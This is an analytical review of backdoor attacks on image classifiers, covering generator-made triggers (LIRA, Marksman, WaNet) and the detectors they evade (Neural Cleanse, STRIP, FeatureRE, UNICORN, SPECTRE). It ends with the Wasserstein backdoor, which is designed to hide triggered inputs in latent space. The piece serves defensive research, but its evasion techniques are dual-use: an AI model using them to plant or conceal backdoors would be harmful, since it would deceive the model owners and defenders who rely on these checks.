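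In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained a generator jointly with the classifier. The generator turns random numbers into a small patch, which the attacker pastes at a random location. The classifier assigned nearly all triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor. For handwritten digits, though, the generator kept producing almost the same patch because the loss did not reward variety. Salem and colleagues got varied patches by adding dropout, which randomly switches off some of a layer's outputs, after the last layer.

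This generator never receives the image it will alter. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), by contrast, the trigger depends on the image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack as using one network to produce the pattern and another that determines its shape and location, with the trigger changing a fixed number of pixels.

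Two additions to the training keep the triggers specific to their images. A diversity loss penalises the generator for giving similar triggers to different images. In the cross-trigger test, the attacker adds one image's trigger to a different image and trains the classifier to ignore it. WaNet later used a similar method, called noise mode, which trains the network to ignore every warp except the trigger.

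Unlike the input-aware attack, LIRA doesn't require triggers to differ between images or to work only on the image they were made for. Its generator could in principle add much the same noise to every image and still meet its objective perfectly. The noise does vary in Doan and colleagues' amplified pictures, but varied noise can still work across images. Li and colleagues found that noise made for one face also worked on others. LIRA's advantage is that its triggers are harder to see. The input-aware attack's triggers are easy to see, and one that Tao and colleagues reproduce is a red horizontal line.

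### Choosing the target at run time

LIRA's attacker has to decide on the target class, or on a rule for assigning targets, before training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, remove that restriction by giving the generator a class $c$ as a second input and requiring

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(c,x)) = c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

The attacker can then take a picture of a cat, $x$, and generate a trigger that makes the model classify it as any chosen class $c$, such as "ship" or "truck". As in LIRA, the triggered image is $T(c,x) = x + g(c,x)$, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. The limit is 0.05, or 12.75 grey levels, ten times LIRA's.

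The generator's objective also has an extra term:

$$\xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{c \ne y} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(c,x)), c\big) - \beta\, \|g_\xi(c,x)\|_2 \Big]$$

where the sum also runs over the training images. The minus sign rewards a larger total change, so that the noise spreads over the whole picture instead of shrinking to a few pixels. Because this reward is missing from the classifier's objective, the two levels no longer collapse into one minimisation as they do in LIRA.

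At a poisoning rate of 10%, Marksman succeeded between 99.7% and 100% of the time on the same four datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. The simple alternative, planting a separate patch for each class, succeeded 49% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet at the same poisoning rate. Raising the rate to 50% increased the patches' success rate to above 95% on every dataset, but lowered clean accuracy by two to six points.

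Marksman's 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet helps explain LIRA's 59%. An attacker who knows an image's true class can carry out the all-to-all attack by using Marksman to generate a trigger for the next class. The trigger specifies the output class, so the model no longer needs to recognise the original object. Marksman's larger pixel budget may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

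Two years before Marksman, Salem and colleagues built a generator that takes the target class as an input, and reported success rates near 100% for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Marksman is therefore not the first attack to allow any target, despite its paper's claim, but it does so with faint noise and for as many as 200 classes.

Doan and colleagues also tested whether the trained generator could be reused. They froze it, used it to poison training data, and trained new classifiers from scratch on that data, some with a different architecture. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, which suggests that someone who controls only the training data could use Marksman.

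Marksman performed much worse in a later test. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a trained Marksman generator to poison 10% of a dataset, and the attack succeeded 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 4% on Tiny ImageNet. With 1% poisoning, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the poisoned images are presented to the classifier. They chose which images would carry a trigger once, before training, so each image appeared in only one version. Marksman's own procedure chooses new images to poison in every batch. If 10% of each batch is poisoned, the chance that a given image never carries a trigger in 100 epochs is $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. The classifier is therefore trained on almost every image both with and without the trigger, and this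 makes the trigger much easier to learn. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, but their setup is closer to real data poisoning, where an attacker hands over a finished dataset and has no control over batches.

### The resemblance to adversarial examples

When discussing the reused generator, Doan and colleagues conjecture that training it is related to approximating the generation of adversarial examples, but they do not develop the idea. If the classifier in LIRA's objective were an honestly trained model whose weights the attacker could not change, the generator's only task would be to find small noise that makes the model output the attacker's label. That is a search for an adversarial example. The attack's success on a poisoned model could therefore come from the planted backdoor, from the ordinary vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples, or from both.

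A NeurIPS reviewer of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) questioned why an attacker would poison the model at all. Nguyen and Tran had written that dynamic triggers are hard to distinguish from adversarial noise. The reviewer replied that any efficient method of finding adversarial examples would also give the attacker a different perturbation for each image, without touching the training. Nguyen and Tran's response did not convince the reviewer, who argued that an attacker with control over training should achieve more than one without it, and that these triggers were very visible and took considerable effort to produce.

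A sample-specific trigger passes the cross-trigger test if it has no effect on images other than the one it was made for. Adversarial noise computed for a particular image often passes too, so passing is weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. A fixed patch that works on every image is somewhat better evidence, although universal adversarial perturbations can also fool a clean model on many images with a single pattern.

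Retraining the model on clean data should protect a victim from a trigger that depends on a rule planted in the model. But if the trigger is really adversarial noise, the retrained model may be just as vulnerable, and inspecting the supply chain would not have helped.

Pang and colleagues offer a way to place both attacks on one scale. Starting from an honest model with weights $\theta_0$, they write the attacker's problem as

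$$\min_{\theta \in F_\delta(\theta_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{x' \in F_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), t\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of images within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $x$, $F_\delta(\theta_0)$ is the set of models whose outputs on other inputs differ from the clean model's by at most $\delta$, and $t$ is the attacker's target label. An adversarial example is the case $\delta = 0$, where only the image can change. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the attacker can change only the model, making it misclassify chosen images that are themselves unaltered. A backdoor changes both the image and the model. Pang and colleagues also found that each kind of change makes the other much more effective, which helps explain why an attacker who can alter the model needs only faint noise.

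The Marksman paper instead argues that its triggers are qualitatively different from adversarial examples because the attacker keeps the generator secret. This argument is weak, because an attacker could also train a generator against a model with no backdoor and keep that generator secret.

### The clean-model control

Applying the same trigger to a clean model directly tests how much the tampering contributes to the attack. The experimenter trains the same architecture on clean data only, runs the triggered test images through it, and subtracts its attack success rate from that of the poisoned model.

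Testing a trigger on a clean model shows whether that trigger depends on the tampering, but not whether the attacker needed to tamper at all. Even if the trigger has no effect on the clean model, other noise of the same size might fool it. To check this, the experimenter would train a new generator against the clean model, with the same limit on pixel changes.

Huang and colleagues ran the first control on CIFAR-10 with a single target class. They trained two clean networks from different random starting weights, used one to compute adversarial noise and tested it on the other. They then trained another network for each kind of trigger, poisoning 1% of its training data.

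| Trigger | Success on a clean model | Success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise towards the target class | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| BadNets patch | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Marksman noise | 0.6% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial noise away from the target class | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues call the first kind of trigger positive, the patch and Marksman neutral, and the last kind negative. The patch is a pure backdoor, since it is useless against a clean model and almost perfect against a poisoned one. Marksman worked much less well here because the attacker could only poison the data. Its noise does almost nothing to a clean model despite a large perturbation budget, which counts against the conjecture that the generator approximates adversarial examples. One possible explanation is that the classifier learns alongside the generator and can adapt to whatever pattern the generator produces,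 so the generator doesn't need to find an existing weakness.

The first row is a mixture. Huang and colleagues deliberately use positive triggers in their attack, because an image already moving towards the target class needs less help from the poisoning. In another test, with a budget of 8 grey levels, they varied the network that computed the noise. When it had the same architecture as the victim, success was 75.5% on a clean model and 96.5% on a poisoned one. With a different architecture, EfficientNet-B0, the figures were 40.9% and 81.6%. Most of the 96.5% success was therefore available without changing the training data, though a reader who saw only that figure would probably attribute all of it to the backdoor.

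Neither the LIRA paper nor its supplement reports the control of running LIRA's triggered test images through clean classifiers. This would have taken very little work, because Doan and colleagues had already trained clean classifiers to compare accuracies.

The closest the Marksman paper comes to these controls is a remark in its appendix about CIFAR-10. When Doan and colleagues set the loss weights so that the classifier was not poisoned, the attack success rate dropped to 0. They don't say whether the generator kept training against this clean classifier. If it did, the experiment is closer to the second control, and the result is surprising, because Huang and colleagues' noise fooled a clean model three times out of four with a smaller perturbation budget, although they hadn't computed it on that model. Marksman's generator may be bad at finding adversarial examples, in which case its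 zero success rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable clean models are.

LIRA would probably pass the first control, because its perturbation budget is a tenth of Marksman's, and Marksman's noise left a clean model almost unaffected. But this is an inference from a related attack with a different objective, tested on one dataset and one target class. The Marksman result also doesn't show whether a generator trained against a clean model could match LIRA's 100% success rate within the same 1.3 grey levels.

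When someone searches a poisoned model for its trigger, finding noise that produces the target class does not show that they have found the backdoor. As *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out, noise that makes the model label a cat as a dog might exploit the planted rule or the features the model normally uses to recognise dogs.

Models in which nobody has planted a backdoor can also have weaknesses that behave almost exactly like one. Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 of these weaknesses, which they call natural backdoors. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In another model, a fixed function that computed a different trigger for each image made the model classify every cat tested as a bird.

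Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its behaviour, so they include natural backdoors, whereas the usual definition requires an attacker to have planted it. Testing the trigger on a clean model can distinguish a natural backdoor from a planted one only if the clean model has the same natural weakness. If it doesn't, the trigger will fail on it, and a model with a natural backdoor will appear to have been tampered with. Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, so the safest comparison is with several clean models trained on the same dataset.

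## Why detectors that search for a trigger or disturb the input miss it

A defender who has just received a model doesn't have the trigger, so they can't test it on clean models. They can try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, or disturb each incoming image and check whether the prediction responds oddly. The standard detectors were developed when most triggers were visible patches, and WaNet and LIRA evade them. The faintness of their triggers only partly explains this, since the same detectors catch some faint triggers and miss some visible patches.

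### How Neural Cleanse finds a patch

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) treat a class as suspicious if an unusually small change is enough to move every image into it. If a backdoor sends every image with a certain 16-pixel square to one class, changing those 16 pixels is enough to move any image into that class. Moving every image into an ordinary class should take a much larger change.

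For each class $t$, the method searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that together work on any image:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Values in between blend the two. The search minimises

$$L(f(x'), t) + \lambda \sum m$$

over a set of clean images, and the sum of the mask values serves as the size of the patch. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, to get a small patch that still sends more than 99% of the images to $t$. It normally finds a working patch for every class, so only the size can reveal a backdoor.

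The anomaly index measures how unusual a size is:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

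Suppose nine classes of a ten-class model need patches of size 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76. If the tenth needs only 12, the median is 67, the MAD is 5, and the index is 55 / 7.4 = 7.4, so Neural Cleanse flags the class. If the tenth needs 58, the median and the MAD stay the same but the index is 9 / 7.4 = 1.2, and the model passes. Neural Cleanse would flag the tenth class only if its patch were smaller than about 52.

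Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models whose triggers covered about 1% or 7% of the image. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the matching clean models. When the trigger was a 4×4 square on traffic signs, the search recovered a patch of size 14.7 in the correct place.

They write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this applies to one class at a time. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be 29 of the 1,283 classes in their face-recognition model. They wrongly flagged 23. However, the clean version of the same model had no class above the threshold, so chance may not fully explain the false flags.

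In the LIRA paper, Doan and colleagues reverse the Neural Cleanse threshold, writing that an index below 2 indicates a backdoor. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) makes the same mistake. Doan and colleagues still correctly count low scores as passes in their own results, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

### Why invisible triggers pass it

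Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on WaNet models for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and celebrity faces. Doan and colleagues ran it on LIRA models for the same datasets, with Tiny ImageNet in place of the faces. Neural Cleanse flagged neither attack on any dataset, and on the digits and CIFAR-10 it gave both a lower anomaly score than a clean model.

These triggers change the whole image, but that alone doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse, which looks for small triggers, misses them. Its mask can take fractional values, so a faint pattern over the whole image also counts as small. On a 32×32 image, a mask value of 0.01 everywhere adds up to about 10, less than the 16 of an opaque 4×4 square. That mask can brighten or darken a mid-grey pixel by 0.005, which is LIRA's entire perturbation budget. If LIRA added the same noise to every image, its trigger would therefore count as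 small, although the search might still fail to find it.

The formula cannot express a change that depends on the image, such as WaNet's warp, which moves edges wherever they are, or LIRA's noise, which a generator computes from the image. The search can therefore only find some other pattern that works, and this is typically about as large as the patterns for the other classes. In a WaNet model whose target class was "airplane", the search produced roughly the shape of an aeroplane, large enough to overwrite the original image, and it produced much the same result in a clean model.

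WaNet also shows that an invisible trigger isn't enough, since Neural Cleanse was the defence that caught the models trained without noise mode.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, found that a backdoored model's output often changes little around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier for a gradient-based search to find. This may help explain why noise mode works. Noise mode trains the model to give the correct label when the warp is slightly wrong, which probably shrinks the region that the search could find.

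The all-to-all results are much less informative. WaNet and LIRA pass Neural Cleanse in that setting too, but a visible patch should also pass, because an all-to-all trigger never sends all images to a single class. Every class is a target, so none stands out in the anomaly index.

Neural Cleanse can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss the patch triggers it was designed for. The search can also find nearly perfect triggers for classes that nobody poisoned, much like the universal adversarial perturbations that fool clean models. A test of a new attack should therefore include a model that Neural Cleanse is known to detect. Nguyen and Tran include such models, the ones without noise mode, but Doan and colleagues compare only clean, WaNet and LIRA models.

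Small differences between scores below 2 mean little. On CIFAR-10, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 0.81 for one backdoored model, 1.65 for another and 1.32 for a clean one. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), which also alters latent representations, reports scores under the threshold on three datasets. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), but it is now easy to pass.

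### Blending other images into the input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) inspects images as they reach a model in use. It blends each incoming image with many clean ones, one at a time, and checks how certain the model is about each blend. Blending a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0 should produce varied, uncertain predictions. But if the 8 carries a trigger for the digit 7, the model keeps predicting 7 with confidence.

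For $N$ blends and $M$ classes, with $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the model gives class $i$ on blend $n$, the detector computes the average entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

This is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class for every blend, and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ when it assigns equal probability to ten classes for every blend. The formula measures only how uncertain the prediction is for each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring the randomness of the predicted classes. A model that predicted a different class for each blend with complete confidence would also score 0.

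The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, by choosing how many false alarms to accept. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images had an entropy below one hundred-millionth, while the lowest among 2,000 clean images was 0.029. STRIP did worst at the same false-alarm rate on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, where it missed 1.85% of triggered images.

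STRIP depends on the trigger working on almost any image, even after that image is blended with others, but the trigger doesn't have to be small or easy to see. When Gao and colleagues made a patch 90% transparent, and so almost imperceptible, STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It also perfectly separated clean images from triggered ones when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image at 70% transparency.

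A sample-specific trigger is different because blending changes the image for which the attacker computed it. Take a triggered image $x + g(x)$ and blend it equally with a clean image $z$:

$$\tfrac12\big(x+g(x)\big) + \tfrac12 z \;=\; \tfrac12(x+z) + \tfrac12 g(x)$$

The generator would add $g\big(\tfrac12(x+z)\big)$ to attack the blended picture, but the picture contains noise computed for $x$, at half strength. With LIRA's budget, that noise changes a pixel by at most 0.64 grey levels, while blending may change it by dozens. Doan and colleagues also attribute LIRA's success to this mismatch, although their formula adds the noise of two triggered images, while STRIP blends the triggered image with clean ones.

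The mismatch matters more when the trigger is specific to one image. Nguyen and Tran's earlier input-aware attack trains the classifier to ignore noise made for another image, so blending should disable it. If noise made for one image also works on others, as Li and colleagues found with faces, blending may interfere with the trigger only by weakening it.

WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but blending disrupts it too. The blended image contains the warped edges of one picture and the unwarped edges of another, and training in noise mode has made the classifier ignore warps that differ from the trigger.

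For both attacks, the entropies of triggered images fell in a similar range to those of clean images on all the datasets tested. The evidence consists of histograms and doesn't include the miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues report. LIRA's histograms also use a different scale, with entropies for Tiny ImageNet running from about 72 to 82, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula can't exceed $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ for 200 classes. LIRA's values still allow a comparison between clean and triggered images, but a defender can't apply Gao and colleagues' thresholds to them.

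Visible triggers can also evade STRIP. Gao and colleagues planted a patch that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered cat image with a truck image, the model may no longer recognise a class on which the patch works. Gao and colleagues consider such attacks beyond what STRIP can reliably detect. Doan and colleagues report that LIRA's all-to-all version passes STRIP, but that attack also depends on the original class, so the result is weak evidence that the faint noise helps it evade detection.

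Blending sometimes stops a trigger from working even when the attacker didn't plan for it. *MISA* (2021) reports models for traffic signs and for small pictures of clothing where the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. If a sticker makes a model misclassify a stop sign, the heat map should be brightest on the sticker. This reveals the trigger only if it is in one place. WaNet and LIRA change the whole image, and in the examples their papers show, the heat maps for triggered images look much like those for clean ones. Doan and colleagues see a small difference for WaNet.

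They explain LIRA's result by arguing that such a small change to the image makes only a minimal difference in latent space. That can't be right in general, because the change is enough to move the image into another class, and Doan, Lao and Li found that imperceptible noise can produce clearly separate latent clusters. The similar heat maps show only that the model's attention is spread over similar regions.

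### Searches that drop the patch assumption

Defenders responded by allowing more complicated triggers and looking for regularities inside the network instead. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, present a detector called FeatureRE. They start from the fact that a backdoor in the all-to-one setting overrides the content of the image. Some activations must therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered image, and those values must produce the target class whatever the other activations are. In latent space, the triggered images then lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface defined by

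$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations, $m$ now selects the relevant ones, $t$ holds their fixed values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

FeatureRE searches jointly for this hyperplane and for a neural network that turns clean images into triggered ones. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the selected activations must vary little between images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. To test a candidate, FeatureRE sets the selected activations of clean images to the fixed values. If the model then assigns more than 80% of these images to the target class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. It does not compare patch sizes across classes, and it checks pairs of source and target classes, so it can also handle all-to-all attacks.

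With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 WaNet models and 19 of 20 models with input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models in each test. K-arm, which searches for a fixed pattern as Neural Cleanse does, detected nine of the WaNet models and two of the input-aware ones. FeatureRE also detected nine of ten all-to-all models and four of five models with Li and colleagues' encoder-generated noise on ImageNet, though five models are too few for a reliable detection rate.

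Many classical reverse-engineering tools struggle with input-aware and sample-specific triggers, according to a 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues. This is true of Neural Cleanse and K-arm, but not of all trigger search methods, as the FeatureRE results show.

The same team took another approach a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but also search for a space in which the trigger is simple:

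$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the image into another form and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, each approximated by a neural network. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the method is the ordinary patch search. A warp is hard to express as a fixed patch of pixels, but it may correspond to a fixed change in another representation.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the recovered trigger worked on new CIFAR-10 images:

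| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended pattern | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Sine stripes | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| WaNet | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.8% | 99.3% |

Neural Cleanse did nearly as well on the blended pattern and the stripes as on the patch, even though the blended pattern and the stripes cover the whole image. It did much worse on WaNet and BppAttack, whose changes depend on the image's own pixels. This supports the argument that Neural Cleanse is limited more by assuming a fixed pattern than by assuming a small trigger.

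A search this flexible might also find a way to make a clean model assign images to a chosen class. UNICORN tries to prevent this by requiring some activations to produce the target class even after it replaces the rest with activations from a different image. Without this constraint, the average success rate of its recovered triggers fell from 94.3% to 64.6% on a different network, so the search evidently depends on the constraint to find the planted backdoor.

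Neither paper tested LIRA. LIRA's generator is a U-Net on every dataset except the digits, and both detectors use U-Nets in their searches, so the detectors could in principle represent its trigger. It is unknown whether they would find noise of about one grey level.

BTI-DBF, a detector from 2024, begins inside the network. As *BAN* (2024) explains, it first tries to separate the activations needed for ordinary classification from those that carry the backdoor. With $A$ for the part of the network that computes the activations and $B$ for the rest, it solves

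$$\min_m \; L\big(B(m\odot A(x)),\,y\big) - L\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)),\,y\big)$$

The activations that the mask keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the others should be useless for this. BTI-DBF then searches for changes to the image that leave the kept activations alone but strongly alter the others.

A mask that keeps every activation satisfies both terms of this objective, because the network classifies well from the kept activations and can't classify from the empty remainder. But such a mask leaves nothing to identify as the backdoor. *BAN* reports that the mask tends towards this solution, and that a modified first step fixes the problem.

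More recent tests show that BTI-DBF also has trouble with triggers spread over the whole image. In *REFINE* (2025), it recovered a BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger was very different from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a dense pattern covering the whole image, giving the defender 5% clean samples. On both CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model's predictions for the images BTI-DBF generated were spread almost evenly over the classes, so the search had not found the target class. *Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF can't separate the pattern from image content in the same pixels. This is plausible, but neither test shows whether the modified version would do better.

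FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all need the activations that carry the backdoor to be separable from those that represent ordinary content. An attacker who controls training can try to mix them. Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against an attack that adds a term to the training objective to penalise this separation. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

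This reduced clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%, compared with an ordinary BadNets model. Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor without the separation must lose either clean accuracy or attack success, because the model then confuses the trigger with ordinary content. Their evidence is a single attack on one dataset, and a better-designed objective might evade the detector with smaller drops.

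## Hiding triggered inputs among clean ones in latent space

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF look for the activations that carry a backdoor, then try to rebuild the trigger. An older family of defences looks instead for the triggered inputs, which tend to form a separate group among the inputs that a model assigns to the target class. These defences work well against many attacks, including some with invisible triggers, so attackers began to train models in which triggered and clean inputs overlap in latent space. The possible overlap depends on which clean inputs the triggered ones are meant to resemble, and attacks differ in this choice.

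### Why triggered inputs form a group

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption of latent separability as follows: the target class splits into a clean cluster and a triggered cluster, while any other class forms a single cluster.

There are two possible explanations for why triggered and clean inputs separate in latent space. To label a triggered cat as an aeroplane, the model has to outweigh everything in the picture that looks like a cat, so it may learn an excessively strong internal signal for the trigger. Recognising a trigger also has little to do with recognising aeroplanes, so the model may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut with its own activations.

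### Three ways to find the group

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the simplest of these defences. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records each image's penultimate-layer activations. For each class, they reduce the activation vectors to about ten dimensions and split them into two clusters with 2-means, so that each point is nearest to its own cluster's mean. Because 2-means splits clean classes too, the defender then measures how distinct the two clusters are, for instance with the silhouette score. They can also retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify the images in it. If the new model classifies most of the images labelled "aeroplane" as cats, someone probably changed their labels.

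Spectral signatures, a defence from Tran, Li and Madry in the same year, scores images along a single direction instead of clustering them. For each class, the defender subtracts the mean latent vector $\mu$ from each image's latent vector $h$, finds the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors vary most, and gives each image the score $(v \cdot (h - \mu))^2$. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network.

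The method works when the trigger itself causes most of the variation. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the class is triggered, the two groups' means differ by $\Delta$, and each group has covariance $\Sigma$ around its own mean. The covariance of the whole class is then

$$\Sigma + \rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

With 150 triggered images among 5,000 clean ones, $\rho(1-\rho)$ is about 0.028. If the clean images vary little along $\Delta$, $v$ points towards the triggered group only when that group is at least about six standard deviations away, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. A closer group can go undetected even if it is completely separate from the clean images.

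SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by rescaling the latent space. It keeps only the directions with the most variance, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which a small share of outliers can't shift far. It uses these estimates to stretch or shrink each direction until clean images vary equally in all of them. It then scores each image by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions that still have too much variance, and removes the highest-scoring images.

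For example, suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the 150 triggered images lie 6 units away in the narrow direction. The triggered images raise the variance there from 1 to about 2, but the variance in the wide direction is 100, so spectral signatures score the images along the wide direction instead. After rescaling, the clean images have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the narrow direction has the largest overall variance, about 2. SPECTRE needs a robust covariance estimate for this step because an ordinary estimate would include the triggered images, and rescaling would then reduce the variance in the narrow direction to 1 as well.

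Qi and colleagues compared these defences on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled triggered images, or 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the share of those images that each defence removed. The last column gives the attack success rate without a defence and after retraining on the data that SPECTRE kept. Qi and colleagues designed the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks to weaken the separation.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Success before / after SPECTRE |
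|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.9% / 0.8% |
| Input-aware trigger | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 97.5% / 7.7% |
| Li and colleagues' encoder noise | 0.39 | 0% | 63.5% | 100% | 95.3% / 1.0% |
| Blended pattern | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 89.0% / 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 76.5% / 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 97.5% / 94.8% |

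Images with the old blended pattern are less separable from clean images in latent space than images with the encoder noise, even though the noise was designed to be invisible. Activation clustering found none of the triggered images for either attack, although SPECTRE's results show that nearly all of them were separable. Activation clustering found 30.6% of the images with the input-aware trigger, averaged over three runs. Its averages for two other attacks in the same test were about 33%, so it may have found nearly all the triggered images in one run and none in the other two.

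SPECTRE also discarded fewer clean images when an ordinary attack was present, about 0.2% compared with about 4% for spectral signatures. An attack that evades only activation clustering and spectral signatures has therefore evaded the two weaker defences.

### The Wasserstein backdoor

Doan and colleagues designed the Wasserstein backdoor to make the clusters merge. Like LIRA, it trains a noise generator together with the classifier, but the generator's objective has an extra penalty $R$:

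$$\xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big) + R(F_c, F_b)$$

Here $F_c$ is the set of latent vectors $h(x_i)$ of clean images and $F_b$ is the set of latent vectors $h(T(x_i))$ of triggered ones. The penalty is a Wasserstein distance, which treats the two sets as piles of earth and measures the cheapest way of moving one onto the other:

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\inf_{\gamma} \int \|u-v\|^2 \, d\gamma(u,v)\Big)^{1/2}$$

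where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for pairing the mass of $\mu$ with the mass of $\nu$.

More common measures of the difference between distributions are little help in improving the trigger when the latent representations of clean and triggered inputs don't overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for instance, equals $\log 2$ for any two groups that don't overlap, however far apart they are, so it doesn't fall when a slightly better trigger brings them closer. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, shrinks steadily as the groups approach each other.

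Finding the cheapest plan is hard in 512 dimensions, the size of the latent space for CIFAR-10. In one dimension it only takes sorting, because the smallest point of one set should go to the smallest of the other, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. With $F^{-1}$ for the inverse of the cumulative distribution function,

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\int_0^1 \big(F_\mu^{-1}(z) - F_\nu^{-1}(z)\big)^2 dz\Big)^{1/2}$$

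Take the clean values 1, 4 and 2 and the triggered values 6, 3 and 5. Sorting gives 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5, 6, with gaps of 2, 3 and 2, so

$$W = \sqrt{\frac{4+9+4}{3}} \approx 2.38$$

Pairing the points in their original order would give gaps of 5, 1 and 3, and a cost of $\sqrt{35/3} \approx 3.42$.

The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut in high dimensions. It projects both sets onto many random lines, computes the one-dimensional distance on each, and takes the root mean square. Many random lines miss whatever separates the two groups, so a reliable estimate typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Doan and colleagues instead project onto the rows of the output layer's weight matrix, rescaled to equal length, because these are the directions that the model uses to tell classes apart. With $W_c$ for the row of class $c$,

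$$R(F_c,F_b) \approx \Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c=1}^{|C|} \big[W(W_c F_c,\; W_c F_b)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

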